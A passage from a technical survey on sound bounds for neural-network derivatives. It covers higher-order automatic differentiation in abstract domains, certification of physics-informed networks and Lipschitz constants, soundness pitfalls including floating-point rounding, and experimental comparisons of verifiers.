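z = w1·x + b1        y = w2·σ(z) + b2        f = w3·σ(y)

f'  = w1·w2·w3 · σ'(y)·σ'(z)
f'' = w1²·w2·w3 · ( w2·σ''(y)·σ'(z)² + σ'(y)·σ''(z) )
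```

The first derivative contains one product of varying quantities, and the second contains three, counting the square. If the program also computes σ′ as s(1 − s) and σ″ as σ′(1 − 2s), where s is the sigmoid's value, the totals rise to three and seven.

The gap widens with depth. In a chain of L neurons, f′ is a product of L local derivatives. The longest term in f″ has 2L − 1 factors, one σ″ from the last neuron and two σ′ from each earlier neuron. In the earlier chain of ten neurons, intervals overestimated each σ′ by a factor of 2.138, and therefore f′ by a factor of about 2,000. The longest term of f″ contains 18 factors of σ′, so its bound is about 870,000 times larger than with exact ranges for σ′, before counting any overestimate of σ″.

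For the two-layer example from the previous section, tanh(1 − tanh(x)) with x between 0 and 1, the ranges of f″ are:

| Method | Range of f″ |
|---|---|
| Intervals, one operation at a time | [−1.440, 1.405] |
| Exact ranges for tanh′ and tanh″, then intervals | [−0.770, 0.650] |
| Exact | [−0.640, 0.529] |

Bounding tanh″ as a single function removes about 85% of the excess width.

### Automatic differentiation of any order

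Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation*, extend dual numbers to derivatives of any order D. Each program variable gets 2ᴰ components, one for every subset of {1, …, D}. For D = 2, a variable a has the components

- a[∅], its value,
- a[1] and a[2], its derivatives with respect to two chosen inputs, and
- a[1,2], its second derivative with respect to both.

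Choosing the same input twice gives an ordinary second derivative. The rules of calculus then become

```
(a·b)[1,2]  = a[∅]·b[1,2] + a[1]·b[2] + a[2]·b[1] + a[1,2]·b[∅]
(f(a))[1,2] = f'(a[∅])·a[1,2] + f''(a[∅])·a[1]·a[2]
```

For higher orders, the product rule sums over all ways to divide the subset between a and b, and the chain rule sums over all ways to partition that subset. Every component is an ordinary program variable, so the result is an ordinary program without loops, and existing abstract transformers apply to it directly.

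Each run gives only one derivative of the highest order, D, so computing all of them for a function of m inputs takes (m + D − 1)!/(D!·(m − 1)!) runs. Second derivatives take 15 runs for a function of five inputs and 307,720 for an image with 784 pixels.

**Reusing shared values.** The generated program computes each function value once and builds the derivatives from it. Every derivative of eˣ is a copy of the stored value, and every derivative of the sigmoid is a polynomial in the stored value s = σ(x). Reusing stored values doesn't change the results of exact or interval arithmetic, but it tightens zonotopes. For x in [−1, 1], the earlier zonotope range for s(1 − s), [0.1966, 0.3034], requires both factors to use the same stored s. If the program computes σ(x) again for the second factor, the two approximation errors get separate noise symbols and no longer cancel, so the range grows to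 [0.1622, 0.3378].

The construction works with any numerical domain that has sound transformers for arithmetic and for the functions in the program. Laurel and colleagues list intervals, octagons (limits on variables and on sums and differences of two variables), zonotopes, DeepPoly and general polyhedra. A domain may also use known facts, such as that odd derivatives of 1/x are always negative. Laurel and colleagues did not use such facts in their zonotope version because doing so added computation without improving precision.

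In a test on a network with five inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 10 neurons, where each input could vary by ±0.01, zonotopes gave tighter bounds than intervals by factors of 4.2 to 4.8 for first derivatives and 3.9 to 7.0 for second derivatives. Bounding the second derivatives took 0.23 seconds with zonotopes and 0.11 seconds with intervals. These factors compare two sound methods, so they do not measure how far the zonotope bounds are from the exact ranges. Both methods bounded each operation separately. Pasado, which came later, bounds operations jointly, but only for first derivatives.

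*TorchLean* also works forward through the network.

*TorchLean* (2026) describes a library for the proof assistant Lean. The library bounds second derivatives on the network's original graph instead of differentiating the backward pass.

### Certifying networks that solve differential equations

∂-CROWN, the hybrid method of *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* described in the previous section, also bounds second derivatives. Let a be the vector of a layer's outputs, a_prev that of the layer before, and y = W·a_prev + b the pre-activations. Differentiating twice with respect to one input gives

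```
a'  = σ'(y)·(W·a_prev')
a'' = σ''(y)·(W·a_prev')² + σ'(y)·(W·a_prev'')
```

where the products apply to each neuron separately. The method treats σ″ as it treats σ′, enclosing it between lines in y, and relaxes the products with McCormick bounds. A last McCormick step handles products in the equation itself, such as u·∂u/∂x. The result is a pair of linear functions of time and position that enclose the residual.

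The paper certifies four tanh networks with five to eight hidden layers, splitting the domain two million times for each residual:

| Equation | Largest squared residual in a million samples | Certified upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

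The first two bounds are about six and seven times the sampled maximum, while the last two are within about 1% of it. Bounding the initial and boundary conditions, which involve at most first derivatives, took between a fraction of a second and 40 minutes. According to the paper, bounds will probably be looser for higher-order equations, because each further derivative acts like additional network depth.

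**Faster certification.** *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* bounds residuals that contain derivatives up to fourth order. A neural operator takes a whole function as input, such as the force along a rod, and returns the solution, also a function. With the input function fixed, the method divides the domain into tens of millions of cells and propagates intervals for the values and derivatives. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = a, it took 29 seconds to confine the largest residual to an interval of width 0.00001 just below 0.1105. For Burgers' equation, it bounded the root-mean-square residual to within 0.004 in about six minutes. These times are not directly comparable with ∂-CROWN's because the networks have only one or two main layers and the tests ran on a large graphics processor.

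The method also handled the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which models chaotic behaviour and contains a fourth derivative. When the researchers fed the network its own predictions for 25 steps, the residual jumped from about 10 to about 100,000 around the tenth step. The certified intervals stayed narrow, so the jump came from a failure of the network, not from loose bounds.

Gründler and colleagues use interval bounds on the Hessian to extend their integral bounds to the squared residual. This bounds the squared residual's average instead of its maximum. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) shows why the choice between average and maximum matters, using a small one-dimensional PINN. The training loss corresponds to a typical residual of about 0.019, but interval bounds over 10,000 pieces show that the residual rises steeply at both ends of the domain.

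**From residual to solution error.** *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) stresses that a small residual does not by itself mean that the network is close to the true solution. How the residual relates to the error depends on the equation. For the Poisson equation on an interval of length ℓ, the solution error e satisfies −e″ = r, where r is the residual. If |r| ≤ ε and the boundary values are off by at most δ, then |e| ≤ ε·ℓ²/8 + δ. The worst case is a constant residual, which makes the error a parabola of height ε·ℓ²/8. In the neural operator tests, this formula gave a bound of 0.0162, compared with an observed error of 0.0031.

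For the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, the certified error bound was 18.03 and the observed error was 0.0007. The residual bound was tight there too, but the equation was close to resonance, where a small residual can in principle cause a large error. Tighter derivative bounds would therefore not help.

### Bounding outputs through curvature

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, use higher derivatives to bound a smooth network's output. Let c be the centre of a ball of radius ε. Their method, HITAB, computes three upper bounds on f over the ball and keeps the smallest:

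```
order 0:  f(c) + L0·ε
order 1:  f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖·ε + L1·ε²/2
order 2:  f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖·ε + max(λ, 0)·ε²/2 + L2·ε³/6
```

L0, L1 and L2 are Lipschitz constants of the function, its gradient and its Hessian, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at c. Comparing the formulas shows that the order-1 bound is at least as tight as the order-0 bound if ε ≤ 2(L0 − ‖∇f(c)‖)/L1, and the order-2 bound is at least as tight as the order-1 bound if ε ≤ 3(L1 − max(λ, 0))/L2.

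The new ingredient is a certified value for L2, which the method computes layer by layer. With one neuron per layer, the rule follows from differentiating σ(w·a + b) three times. Let B1, B2 and B3 bound the absolute first, second and third derivatives of a, and let S1, S2 and S3 do the same for σ. Then the third derivative of the next layer's output is at most

|w|³·S3·B1³ + 3w²·S2·B1·B2 + |w|·S1·B3.

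For tanh, the absolute values of the first three derivatives are at most S1 = 1, S2 ≈ 0.770 and S3 = 2. In a network with one neuron per layer and all weights equal to 1, the bound on the third derivative is 2 after one layer, 5.78 after two and 11.33 after three. For wider layers, the general rule uses norms of the weight matrices and adds absolute values throughout, so terms with opposite signs never cancel.

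To bound the quadratic term over a box, Entesari and Fazlyab enclose the box in a ball, which loosens the bound by multiplying the term by the number of inputs n. For a cube with half-width ε, the largest ε at which the second-order bound is guaranteed to be tighter than the first-order bound shrinks by a factor of √n. Our own simple alternative is to bound the quadratic term entry by entry. If input i varies by at most dᵢ around c, the term is at most half the sum of max(Hᵢᵢ, 0)·dᵢ² over all i and |Hᵢⱼ|·dᵢ·dⱼ over all i ≠ j. Either bound can be smaller, so an implementation can compute both.

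The test case was a drone with six state variables, steered by a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The comparison method used only first-order Taylor bounds, with constants computed for each region.

| Tolerance | Method | Regions examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | First order | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 120,000 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | First order | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
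| 0.001 | HITAB | 435,000 | 531 s |

At the finer tolerance, HITAB examined about a quarter as many regions but saved almost no time, because each region took about 3.5 times as long. The experiment did not include linear bound propagation.

### When a Taylor bound beats linear bounds

A network with two sigmoid neurons and a direct connection from the input shows both outcomes:

h(x) = σ(x + 1) + σ(x − 1) − 0.3932x, for x between −r and r.

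At x = 0, h equals 1 and its slope is almost 0. Its second derivative is exactly 0 because one neuron bends downward as much as the other bends upward. The table gives upper bounds on h. The linear bounds use the best possible tangent for each r.

| Method | r = 0.25 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds | 1.0028 | 1.0409 | 1.1241 |
| Order 1, curvature bounded on the interval | 1.0006 | 1.0481 | 1.3742 |
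| Order 1, global constant L1 = 0.1925 | 1.0060 | 1.0962 | 1.3849 |
| Order 2, global constant L2 = 0.25 | 1.0007 | 1.0417 | 1.3334 |
| Exact | 1.0002 | 1.0124 | 1.1028 |

For r = 0.25, the linear method must bound σ(x − 1) from above with a chord, which is 0.0028 too high at the centre. The other neuron's line cannot compensate for this. The Taylor bound uses the sum of the two second derivatives, which have opposite signs. Each is between 0.078 and 0.096 in size, so their sum stays within ±0.018. With the global constant L1, this cancellation disappears and the order-1 bound is worse than the linear one.

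For r = 2, all the Taylor bounds are much too loose, because their error terms grow with r² or r³. The lines follow the flattening of the sigmoids, so their error grows more slowly.

Reversing the sign of the second neuron changes the outcome even on small intervals. The function σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1) peaks at x = 0 with value 0.4621. For r up to 1, the tangents to the two sigmoids at x = 0 have equal slopes that cancel in the difference, so linear bounds give this maximum exactly. For r = 1, the order-2 Taylor bound is looser, at 0.5038.

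Taylor bounds of this kind also need a smooth network. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) points out that the usual remainder formula is invalid for ReLU networks and uses CROWN for them instead. Even for smooth networks, a tight bound on the Hessian can be hard to compute, according to *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026). That paper bounds how far a network can deviate from its tangent at a chosen point without using second derivatives. It subtracts the tangent from CROWN's linear bounds and takes the extreme values of the difference over the box.

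## Checking that a derivative bound is sound

A joint bound depends on input ranges, a fitted plane, an error allowance and a list of points where the verifier evaluated the error. Any plane is sound with the right allowance, but if one of the other parts is wrong, the bound can be too narrow. Such a bound is easy to mistake for a very tight one. The six checks below follow the order of the verifier's work.

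### Input ranges

The soundness proof for f′(x)·y covers only values of x and y inside the given ranges. Laurel and colleagues say Pasado requires sound transformers for the program's ordinary values, so their theorems don't guarantee a sound derivative bound if those ranges are wrong.

Estimating a pre-activation's range by running the network on random inputs can give a range that is too narrow. If the pre-activation is the sum of 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, its true range is [−100, 100]. The sums from a million random inputs will probably stay within about ±30, because positive and negative values mostly cancel. Random tests of the finished bound miss the error for the same reason. Setting every input to 1 exposes it. If the weights have both signs, the equivalent test sets each input to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its weight.

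A range may also fail outside the region it was computed for. For example, after a split, a range computed for one half may not hold on the other. Ranges tightened by clipping hold only where the property is still unproved. An implementation should therefore store each range with its region.

### The largest error

The error allowance D has to cover the whole box, not just the sampled points. For example, with y fixed at 1 and x between −6 and 10, fitting a line to σ′(x)·y at five evenly spaced points gives 0.04836 − 0.002684x. The table also includes x = 0, which was not used in the fit.

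| x | σ′(x) | Fitted line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0645 | −0.0620 |
| −2 | 0.1050 | 0.0537 | 0.0513 |
| 0 (not on the grid) | 0.2500 | 0.0484 | 0.2016 |
| 2 | 0.1050 | 0.0430 | 0.0620 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0323 | −0.0298 |
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0215 | −0.0215 |

The largest error on the grid is 0.0620. With that allowance, the upper line is 0.1104 at x = 0, where the true value is 0.25. The actual largest error is about 0.2017 and occurs close to the peak. Checking a point near 0 shows that the bound is false, but a test that reuses the same five points will always pass.

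A margin for the gaps between grid points, as described earlier, would make the sampled allowance sound but raise it to 0.260.

### Every root

To find the largest error exactly, the verifier has to solve σ″(x) = −0.002684, which has two solutions, x ≈ 0.02 and x ≈ 5.91. Ordinary Newton iteration follows the tangent from one guess to the next and stops at a single solution. Starting from the middle of the range, x = 2, it moves to 3.99, 4.90 and 5.55 and settles at 5.91. A verifier that stops there evaluates the error at −6, 5.91 and 10 and gets 0.0620, the same unsound allowance as before.

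Plain bisection also fails, because it needs a change of sign and σ″(x) + 0.002684 is positive at both ends of the range. It becomes reliable if the verifier first splits the range at ±1.317, where σ″ switches between increasing and decreasing. Each piece then contains at most one root, and the signs at its ends show whether there is one.

For functions whose turning points are unknown, a verified form of Newton's method works on intervals. To find the roots of h in an interval X with midpoint m, it computes

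N = m − h(m)/h′(X),

where h′(X) is an interval containing every slope of h on X. By the mean value theorem, every root in X also lies in N. If N and X don't overlap, X has no root. If N lies inside X, there is exactly one. If h′(X) contains 0, the method splits X and tries again.

Both methods usually return a short interval around each root rather than the exact root. The verifier should bound the error over that whole interval, because evaluating the error at one approximate root can slightly underestimate the maximum.

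### Domain conditions

The proof of the quotient rule in the appendix by Laurel and colleagues assumes that the range of the divisor x₂ excludes 0. Suppose an implementation does not check this, and let x₁ = y₁ = 1, y₂ = 2 and x₂ lie between −1 and 2. The expression is then (x₂ − 2)/x₂², which equals −3 at x₂ = −1 and 0 at x₂ = 2. The only other candidate for an extremum, x₂ = 4, is outside the range. The program never divides by 0, so it returns [−3, 0] without an error, although the expression equals −190 at x₂ = 0.1.

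An imprecise range can violate the condition even when the function itself satisfies it. For x between 0 and 2, the standard zonotope product gives x² the range [−2, 4], so x² + 1 appears to lie in [−1, 5]. A verifier dividing by x² + 1 must then tighten the range, split the region or return all real numbers. Intersecting with the interval range of x², [0, 4], solves the problem here.

The input range must be positive for logarithms and for the derivative of √x, which grows without limit near 0. Invalid operations often return "not a number" (NaN), and every ordering comparison with NaN is false. A test that reports a failure only when "value > upper limit" will therefore pass if the value is NaN. The test should require "lower limit ≤ value ≤ upper limit" to be true.

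### Kinks

A method designed for smooth functions can miss an entire piece of a function with kinks. HardSigmoid, a piecewise linear version of the sigmoid, is 0 up to x = −3, x/6 + 1/2 between −3 and 3, and 1 above 3. On [−4, 4], its derivative is 0 at both endpoints, and its second derivative is 0 wherever it exists. A search that checks only the endpoints and the isolated roots of f″ therefore finds only the value 0 and returns [0, 0]. But the derivative is 1/6 at any test point between −3 and 3, so the correct bound is [0, 1/6].

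The verifier can fix this by collecting the slopes of all pieces that overlap the range and returning the smallest interval containing them. This interval also covers the Clarke Jacobian at the kinks. If a range ends exactly at a kink, the verifier should include the slopes on both sides.

### Composition

The last check is that the transformers remain sound when chained together. As shown earlier, a chain is sound if each transformer in it is sound for every abstract element, because the output of one is then a valid input for the next. The chain can therefore combine standard transformers for values with joint bounds for derivatives.

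In a program with several variables, a sound bound must contain every combination of values they can take together, so correct ranges for each variable are not enough. Suppose x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, and an implementation encloses both squares as 0.5 + 0.5ε₃. Each square has the correct range, [0, 1], but the implementation has mistakenly used the same new symbol for both. Subtracting them therefore gives exactly 0, while the true difference at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 is 1. Tests that check one variable at a time miss this mistake, so some tests must also check sums and differences.

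### Rounding in the verifier

All six checks assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Laurel and colleagues state that their implementation of Pasado makes the same assumption and is therefore not floating-point sound, although sound versions of the operations exist.

Rounding matters most when a bound is close to 0. Consider three identical neurons and a direct connection:

f(x) = 1.05σ(x) + 1.05σ(x) + 1.05σ(x) − 0.787x, for x between −1 and 1.

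The largest slope is 0.0005, at x = 0, so f rises there. Now suppose the verifier keeps three significant digits and computes an upper limit on the slope:

| Step | Exact | Rounded to nearest | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 · 0.25 | 0.2625 | 0.262 | 0.263 |
| Sum of three such products | 0.7875 | 0.786 | 0.789 |
| Subtract 0.787 | 0.0005 | −0.001 | 0.002 |

The product 0.2625 is halfway between two three-digit numbers, and under the usual rule it rounds to the one with an even last digit, 0.262. Rounding to nearest therefore produces a false proof that f decreases everywhere. Outward rounding, which moves upper limits up and lower limits down, gives 0.002, which does not settle whether f decreases everywhere.

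The coefficients of a zonotope cannot be rounded outward, because a noise symbol can be positive or negative, so the verifier adds the rounding error as a separate term. For example, it replaces 0.2625ε₁ with 0.262ε₁ + 0.0005ε_new. In Pasado, the regression coefficients need no adjustment for rounding, because any plane gives a sound bound if D covers the error. The verifier must still compute the error at each candidate point with outward rounding and round D up. Substituting the zonotopes of x and y into the plane also adds rounding errors.

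Another option is to bound the total rounding error in advance. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses the standard model, in which each operation returns the exact result times 1 + δ, with |δ| ≤ u. The model adds a tiny absolute error for products and quotients extremely close to 0, and it applies only if no number becomes too large to store. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6·10⁻⁸. For a sum of n products, the error is at most about n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values. This error bound does not shrink when the products cancel. In the example, the slope is only 0.0005, but the error bound depends on terms whose absolute values add up to about 1.6.

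### Rounding in the deployed network

Even when a verifier rounds correctly, it proves a property of the network as a function on real numbers. The deployed network rounds at almost every step, so its output changes in small jumps, and the derivative of the real-number function does not describe it exactly.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its guarantees hold for the network computed in real arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed network. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. In single precision, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. A verifier that uses the second order gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers but excludes the 0 that a network using the first order would compute.

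Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic covers a deployed network's result if it follows the same fixed order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the network. The guarantee does not hold if the order is unknown or changes between runs, as it can on parallel hardware. They tested well-known verifiers on networks designed to be sensitive to these differences, and none was practically sound. They think practical soundness will require strong assumptions about where and how the network runs.

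**Lipschitz certificates.** Murray studies the same gap for proofs based on Lipschitz constants, an important use of derivative bounds. Murray started with a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding error. Murray still found false certificates for three ordinary single-precision image classifiers, but only for input changes of about 10⁻⁶ or less. A search at the usual sizes found none. Murray then altered the weights to create large intermediate values that cancel in exact arithmetic. The altered digit classifier kept 98.3% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the deployed network classified differently.

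A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the real-number constant L and adds separate allowances for rounding. Let m be the computed margin between the top class and another class at input x. Let E₀ limit the rounding error of the margin at x, and let E₁ limit it anywhere within distance r of x. Going from the computed to the real margin at x costs at most E₀, moving to another input costs at most L·r, and returning to the computed margin costs at most E₁. The answer is safe if, for every other class,

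m − L·r − E₀ − E₁ > 0.

With m = 0.5, L = 4 and r = 0.1, the real-number check leaves 0.1 to spare, so the certificate holds only if the two rounding allowances total less than 0.1.

This check works with any L that is valid around x, including a local constant from derivative bounds. However, the theorem assumes that the activation function itself causes no rounding. This is true of ReLU but not of the sigmoid or tanh, for which Murray expects an additional error term.

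Accounting for rounding lowered the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of the six models evaluated. On the sixth, a classifier for small colour photographs, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Using measurements from a double-precision run of the same network raised it to 33.0%. The check took milliseconds per input. It certified no inputs in 16-bit precision.

Murray also tested a GPU version of DeepPoly that accounts for rounding at each product. Its single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of five models. Derivative programs contain even more products, so the same approach could have this problem with them too. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, the main public tool for derivative bounds, assumes real arithmetic for both the network and its own computation.

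The same reasoning applies to proofs of monotonicity, although this extension is our own. Suppose a derivative bound shows that the real-number function rises with a slope of at least s, and the deployed output is always within E of that function's output. When the input rises by t, the deployed output rises by at least s·t − 2E, so it is guaranteed to increase only if t is larger than 2E/s. With s = 0.001 and E = 10⁻⁶, this threshold is 0.002.

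### Automated search and proof

Software can take over part of the work of designing a transformer and proving it sound. Two recent systems do this in different ways.

**Searching among sound bounds.** The family of sound bounds in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* comes from a formula that the method generates for each block of code and description of its inputs. One of the paper's examples needs a lower bound on y − x, where x ≤ 10, 1 ≤ y ≤ 11 and x − y + 1 ≤ 0. With intervals alone, the best bound is 1 − 10 = −9. Since x − y + 1 is never positive, adding any multiple λ ≥ 0 of it can only lower the expression:

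y − x ≥ y − x + λ(x − y + 1) = (1 − λ)(y − x) + λ.

For λ between 0 and 1, using the interval bound for y − x on the right gives a lower bound of −9 + 10λ. Every λ in this range gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. As gradient steps increase λ from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and then 1, the bound rises from −9 to −6, −3 and then 1, which is the exact minimum.

The bounds are sound because of this inequality, called weak duality, and not because of the search. For quadratic expressions, the family is still sound but may not include the exact minimum. An implementation can round λ freely as long as it keeps λ in its permitted range and rounds the resulting bound in the safe direction.

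The evaluation covers three general-purpose domains for program analysis: differences between variables, octagons and polyhedra. Of the three derivative rules, only the product rule fits the method.

In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, a language model writes an abstract transformer in a small specialized programming language. A syntax checker looks for errors, and a second model tries to repair them. The system then accepts the transformer only if a solver proves it sound.

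When a proof fails, the Z3 solver returns counterexamples. The system samples points from them and measures how far the function lies outside the proposed bounds. It uses this score only to guide the next attempt.

The paper's main example is HardSigmoid in the DeepPoly domain. For ranges that extend past both kinks, one early candidate used the line joining the two endpoints as both the lower and the upper bound. On [−4, 4] this line is x/8 + 1/2, which is wrong by 0.125 at both kinks. By hand, we can find a sound pair for the same range:

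(x + 3)/7 ≤ HardSigmoid(x) ≤ (x + 4)/7.

It is enough to check both lines at −4, −3, 3 and 4, because the function is straight in between.

According to the paper, the system matched handcrafted transformers for common nonlinear operations and found sound ones for complex operations that had none in the literature. It targets the network's values, not its derivatives. Extending it to σ′(x)·y would require either a prover that can handle exponentials, such as the dReal solver used in LinSyn, or proven facts about σ′ that the solver can assume. The proof also assumes real arithmetic, so the code that runs the transformer still has to round safely.

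### A test routine

Testing is a cheap way to find mistakes before attempting a proof, and it can catch coding errors that a proof on paper does not cover. A useful routine checks every intermediate bound, because slack in later steps can hide an unsound one:

```
for each test region:
    compute and store all ranges and linear bounds
    choose test points:
        corners of the region (a selection if there are many)
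        random points, different from those used for fitting
        points found by searching for the smallest gap to a bound
    at each test point:
        run the network and its derivative program in double precision
        check every value and derivative against its range
        check every linear bound at the actual values of its variables
        check some sums and differences of variables
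for each joint bound:
    test it separately over its own box of x and y,
    including the ends, the computed roots and points beside each kink
```

The separate test matters because the network may never produce some combinations of x and y that the joint bound is meant to cover. A test of the whole network cannot reveal a mistake in the bound for those combinations.

If an apparent violation is no larger than the test's rounding error, the test should be repeated at that point with higher precision. At an exact kink, automatic differentiation can return a value outside the Clarke Jacobian, as it did for I(x) earlier, so the test should use points on either side of the kink.

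Testing can show that a bound is unsound, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove it sound. Checking only the corners of the box is enough only when a theorem guarantees that the extremes occur there, as it does for the product rule but not the quotient rule. Random points quickly expose a bound that fails on a large part of the box. For example, the five-point fit from earlier gives a bound that fails on about a quarter of its range, so ten random points will expose it about 94% of the time. But if a bound fails on only a millionth of the box, 10,000 random points will miss the failure 99% of the time.

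## What tighter bounds have proved in experiments

A sound bound can still be too wide to prove anything. Experiments show how much tighter the newer bounds are in practice and which proofs they make possible. Most of them compare a new bound with an older one. If both are sound and the new one is ten times smaller, the older one was at least ten times too large. The new bound could still be far too large itself, and limiting its error requires the exact value or a lower bound on that value. For a Lipschitz constant, the size of the derivative at any single input is a lower bound, which can be found with one gradient computation.

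### Haze on digit images

In 2023, Laurel and colleagues tested Pasado, their method that bounds each rule of calculus in one step, on networks that classify handwritten digits. They modeled haze by changing each pixel xᵢ to (1 − α)xᵢ + α, and bounded how fast the network's output can change with α, for α up to a chosen maximum. For comparison, they ran the same kind of derivative program on intervals and on standard zonotopes.

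The gain depended on the range of α and the size of the network. When the maximum α was below 0.001, Pasado and zonotopes gave nearly the same bounds, because the local derivatives hardly change over such a narrow range and neither method loses much precision. When the maximum was above 0.01, Pasado's bounds for a five-layer network were between 4 and 100 times smaller than the zonotope bounds, on average over 1,000 images. They were up to 182 times smaller on a larger feed-forward network, and up to 2,750 times smaller on the largest of three convolutional networks, in a test on 30 images. This growth fits the earlier calculation, in which every layer multiplies the overestimate by another factor.

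Pasado's extra cost shrank as the networks grew:

| Network | Intervals | Zonotopes | Pasado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 0.0034 s | 0.0021 s | 0.064 s |
| Five layers | 0.0047 s | 0.0053 s | 0.135 s |
| Large feed-forward | 0.054 s | 0.361 s | 1.49 s |
| Smallest convolutional | 3.38 s | 3.64 s | 4.70 s |
| Largest convolutional | 115 s | 212 s | 191 s |

Pasado took 30 times as long as zonotopes on the three-layer network, but it was slightly faster on the largest network because it creates fewer noise symbols.

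The ratio of 2,750 means the zonotope bound was at least 2,750 times too large. The paper gives no exact constants or lower bounds, so it does not show how far Pasado's bound is from the true constant. It reports that Pasado lowered the bound by up to 1.99·10¹¹. If that happened at the same setting as the largest ratio, the zonotope bound was about 199 billion and Pasado's about 72 million.

A constant of 72 million is still too large to certify much. If the correct class leads by 10 points and the constant applies to that lead, the answer is certified only for changes in α smaller than 10/72,000,000, or about 1.4·10⁻⁷. The ranges of α in this test extended to about 0.63.

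### Networks with known constants

Exact values are available for small ReLU networks. In 2022, Shi and colleagues compared their sloped lines for the ReLU derivative with several other methods, including LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis. One test used a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer. Each input could vary within the same radius around a fixed point, and LipMIP was limited to 1,000 seconds.

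| Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, LipMIP | 15.49 | 15.71 | out of time | out of time |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| Sloped lines | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| Sloped lines, branch and bound | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |
| LipSDP | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
| Product of the matrices' norms | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |

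The methods in the last two rows bound the constant over all inputs at once, so their results do not depend on the radius. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization. It bounds the constant for the Euclidean norm, so Shi and colleagues multiplied its result by √16 = 4 and presented it for reference only.

At radius 0.01, all the local methods find the exact value. At 0.05, the bound from sloped lines is 1.8% too high, or 0.7% with branch and bound. LipMIP took 404 seconds to find the exact value, while the sloped-line method took 5 seconds alone and 14 with branch and bound.

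The table also gives a limit on the error at the larger radii, where LipMIP ran out of time. A larger region contains the smaller one, so its constant is at least as large. The true constant at radius 0.1 is therefore between 15.71 and 16.30, and the best bound is at most 4% too high. At radius 0.2, the true constant is between 15.71 and 27.27. Both local methods are looser than LipSDP at this radius even after branch and bound, and without it they are looser than the product of norms. An implementation should therefore also compute a global bound that takes little compute, and keep the smaller result.

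Depth increases the advantage of sloped lines. With 32 neurons per layer and a depth of four, the exact Lipschitz constant is 12.32, which took LipMIP 382 seconds to find. Sloped lines with branch and bound gave a bound of 12.36 in 16 seconds, and RecurJac gave 13.95. At a depth of eight, no exact value is available. Sloped lines alone gave 35.64, and adding branch and bound lowered this to 30.32. RecurJac gave 195.16, which is looser than the product of norms, 180.87.

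### Larger image classifiers

Shi and colleagues also tested networks far beyond the reach of exact methods. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has larger photographs and more classes. The table gives averages over 100 test images, computed without branch and bound. The last column gives the time for the sloped lines.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Sloped lines | Time |
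|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20 neurons per hidden layer | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| Digits, two convolutional layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, two convolutional layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
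| TinyImageNet, four convolutional layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The layer sizes in the paper imply that the two CIFAR-10 networks have about 54,000 and 94,000 hidden neurons. RecurJac's original code could not handle the photograph networks, so Shi and colleagues built its looser constant intervals into their own program. These rows therefore compare two relaxations within the same software, so they are better evidence for the sloped lines than a comparison between separate tools. The sloped lines lower the bound by a factor of about 4 to 5 with two convolutional layers, and by factors of 12 and 28 with four.

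The bounds for the deeper networks remain weak in absolute terms. With a constant of about one million, changing every input by 0.004, or about one brightness level for pixel values between 0 and 1, could move a score by up to 4,200.

On the small digit network, branch and bound lowered the average bound from 688 to 397 in 52 seconds. The one-pass bound was therefore at least 1.7 times too high on average, and RecurJac's was at least 2.7 times too high. On the convolutional digit network, a minute of splitting lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459. That network has about 9,000 hidden neurons, and each split fixes the sign of only one.

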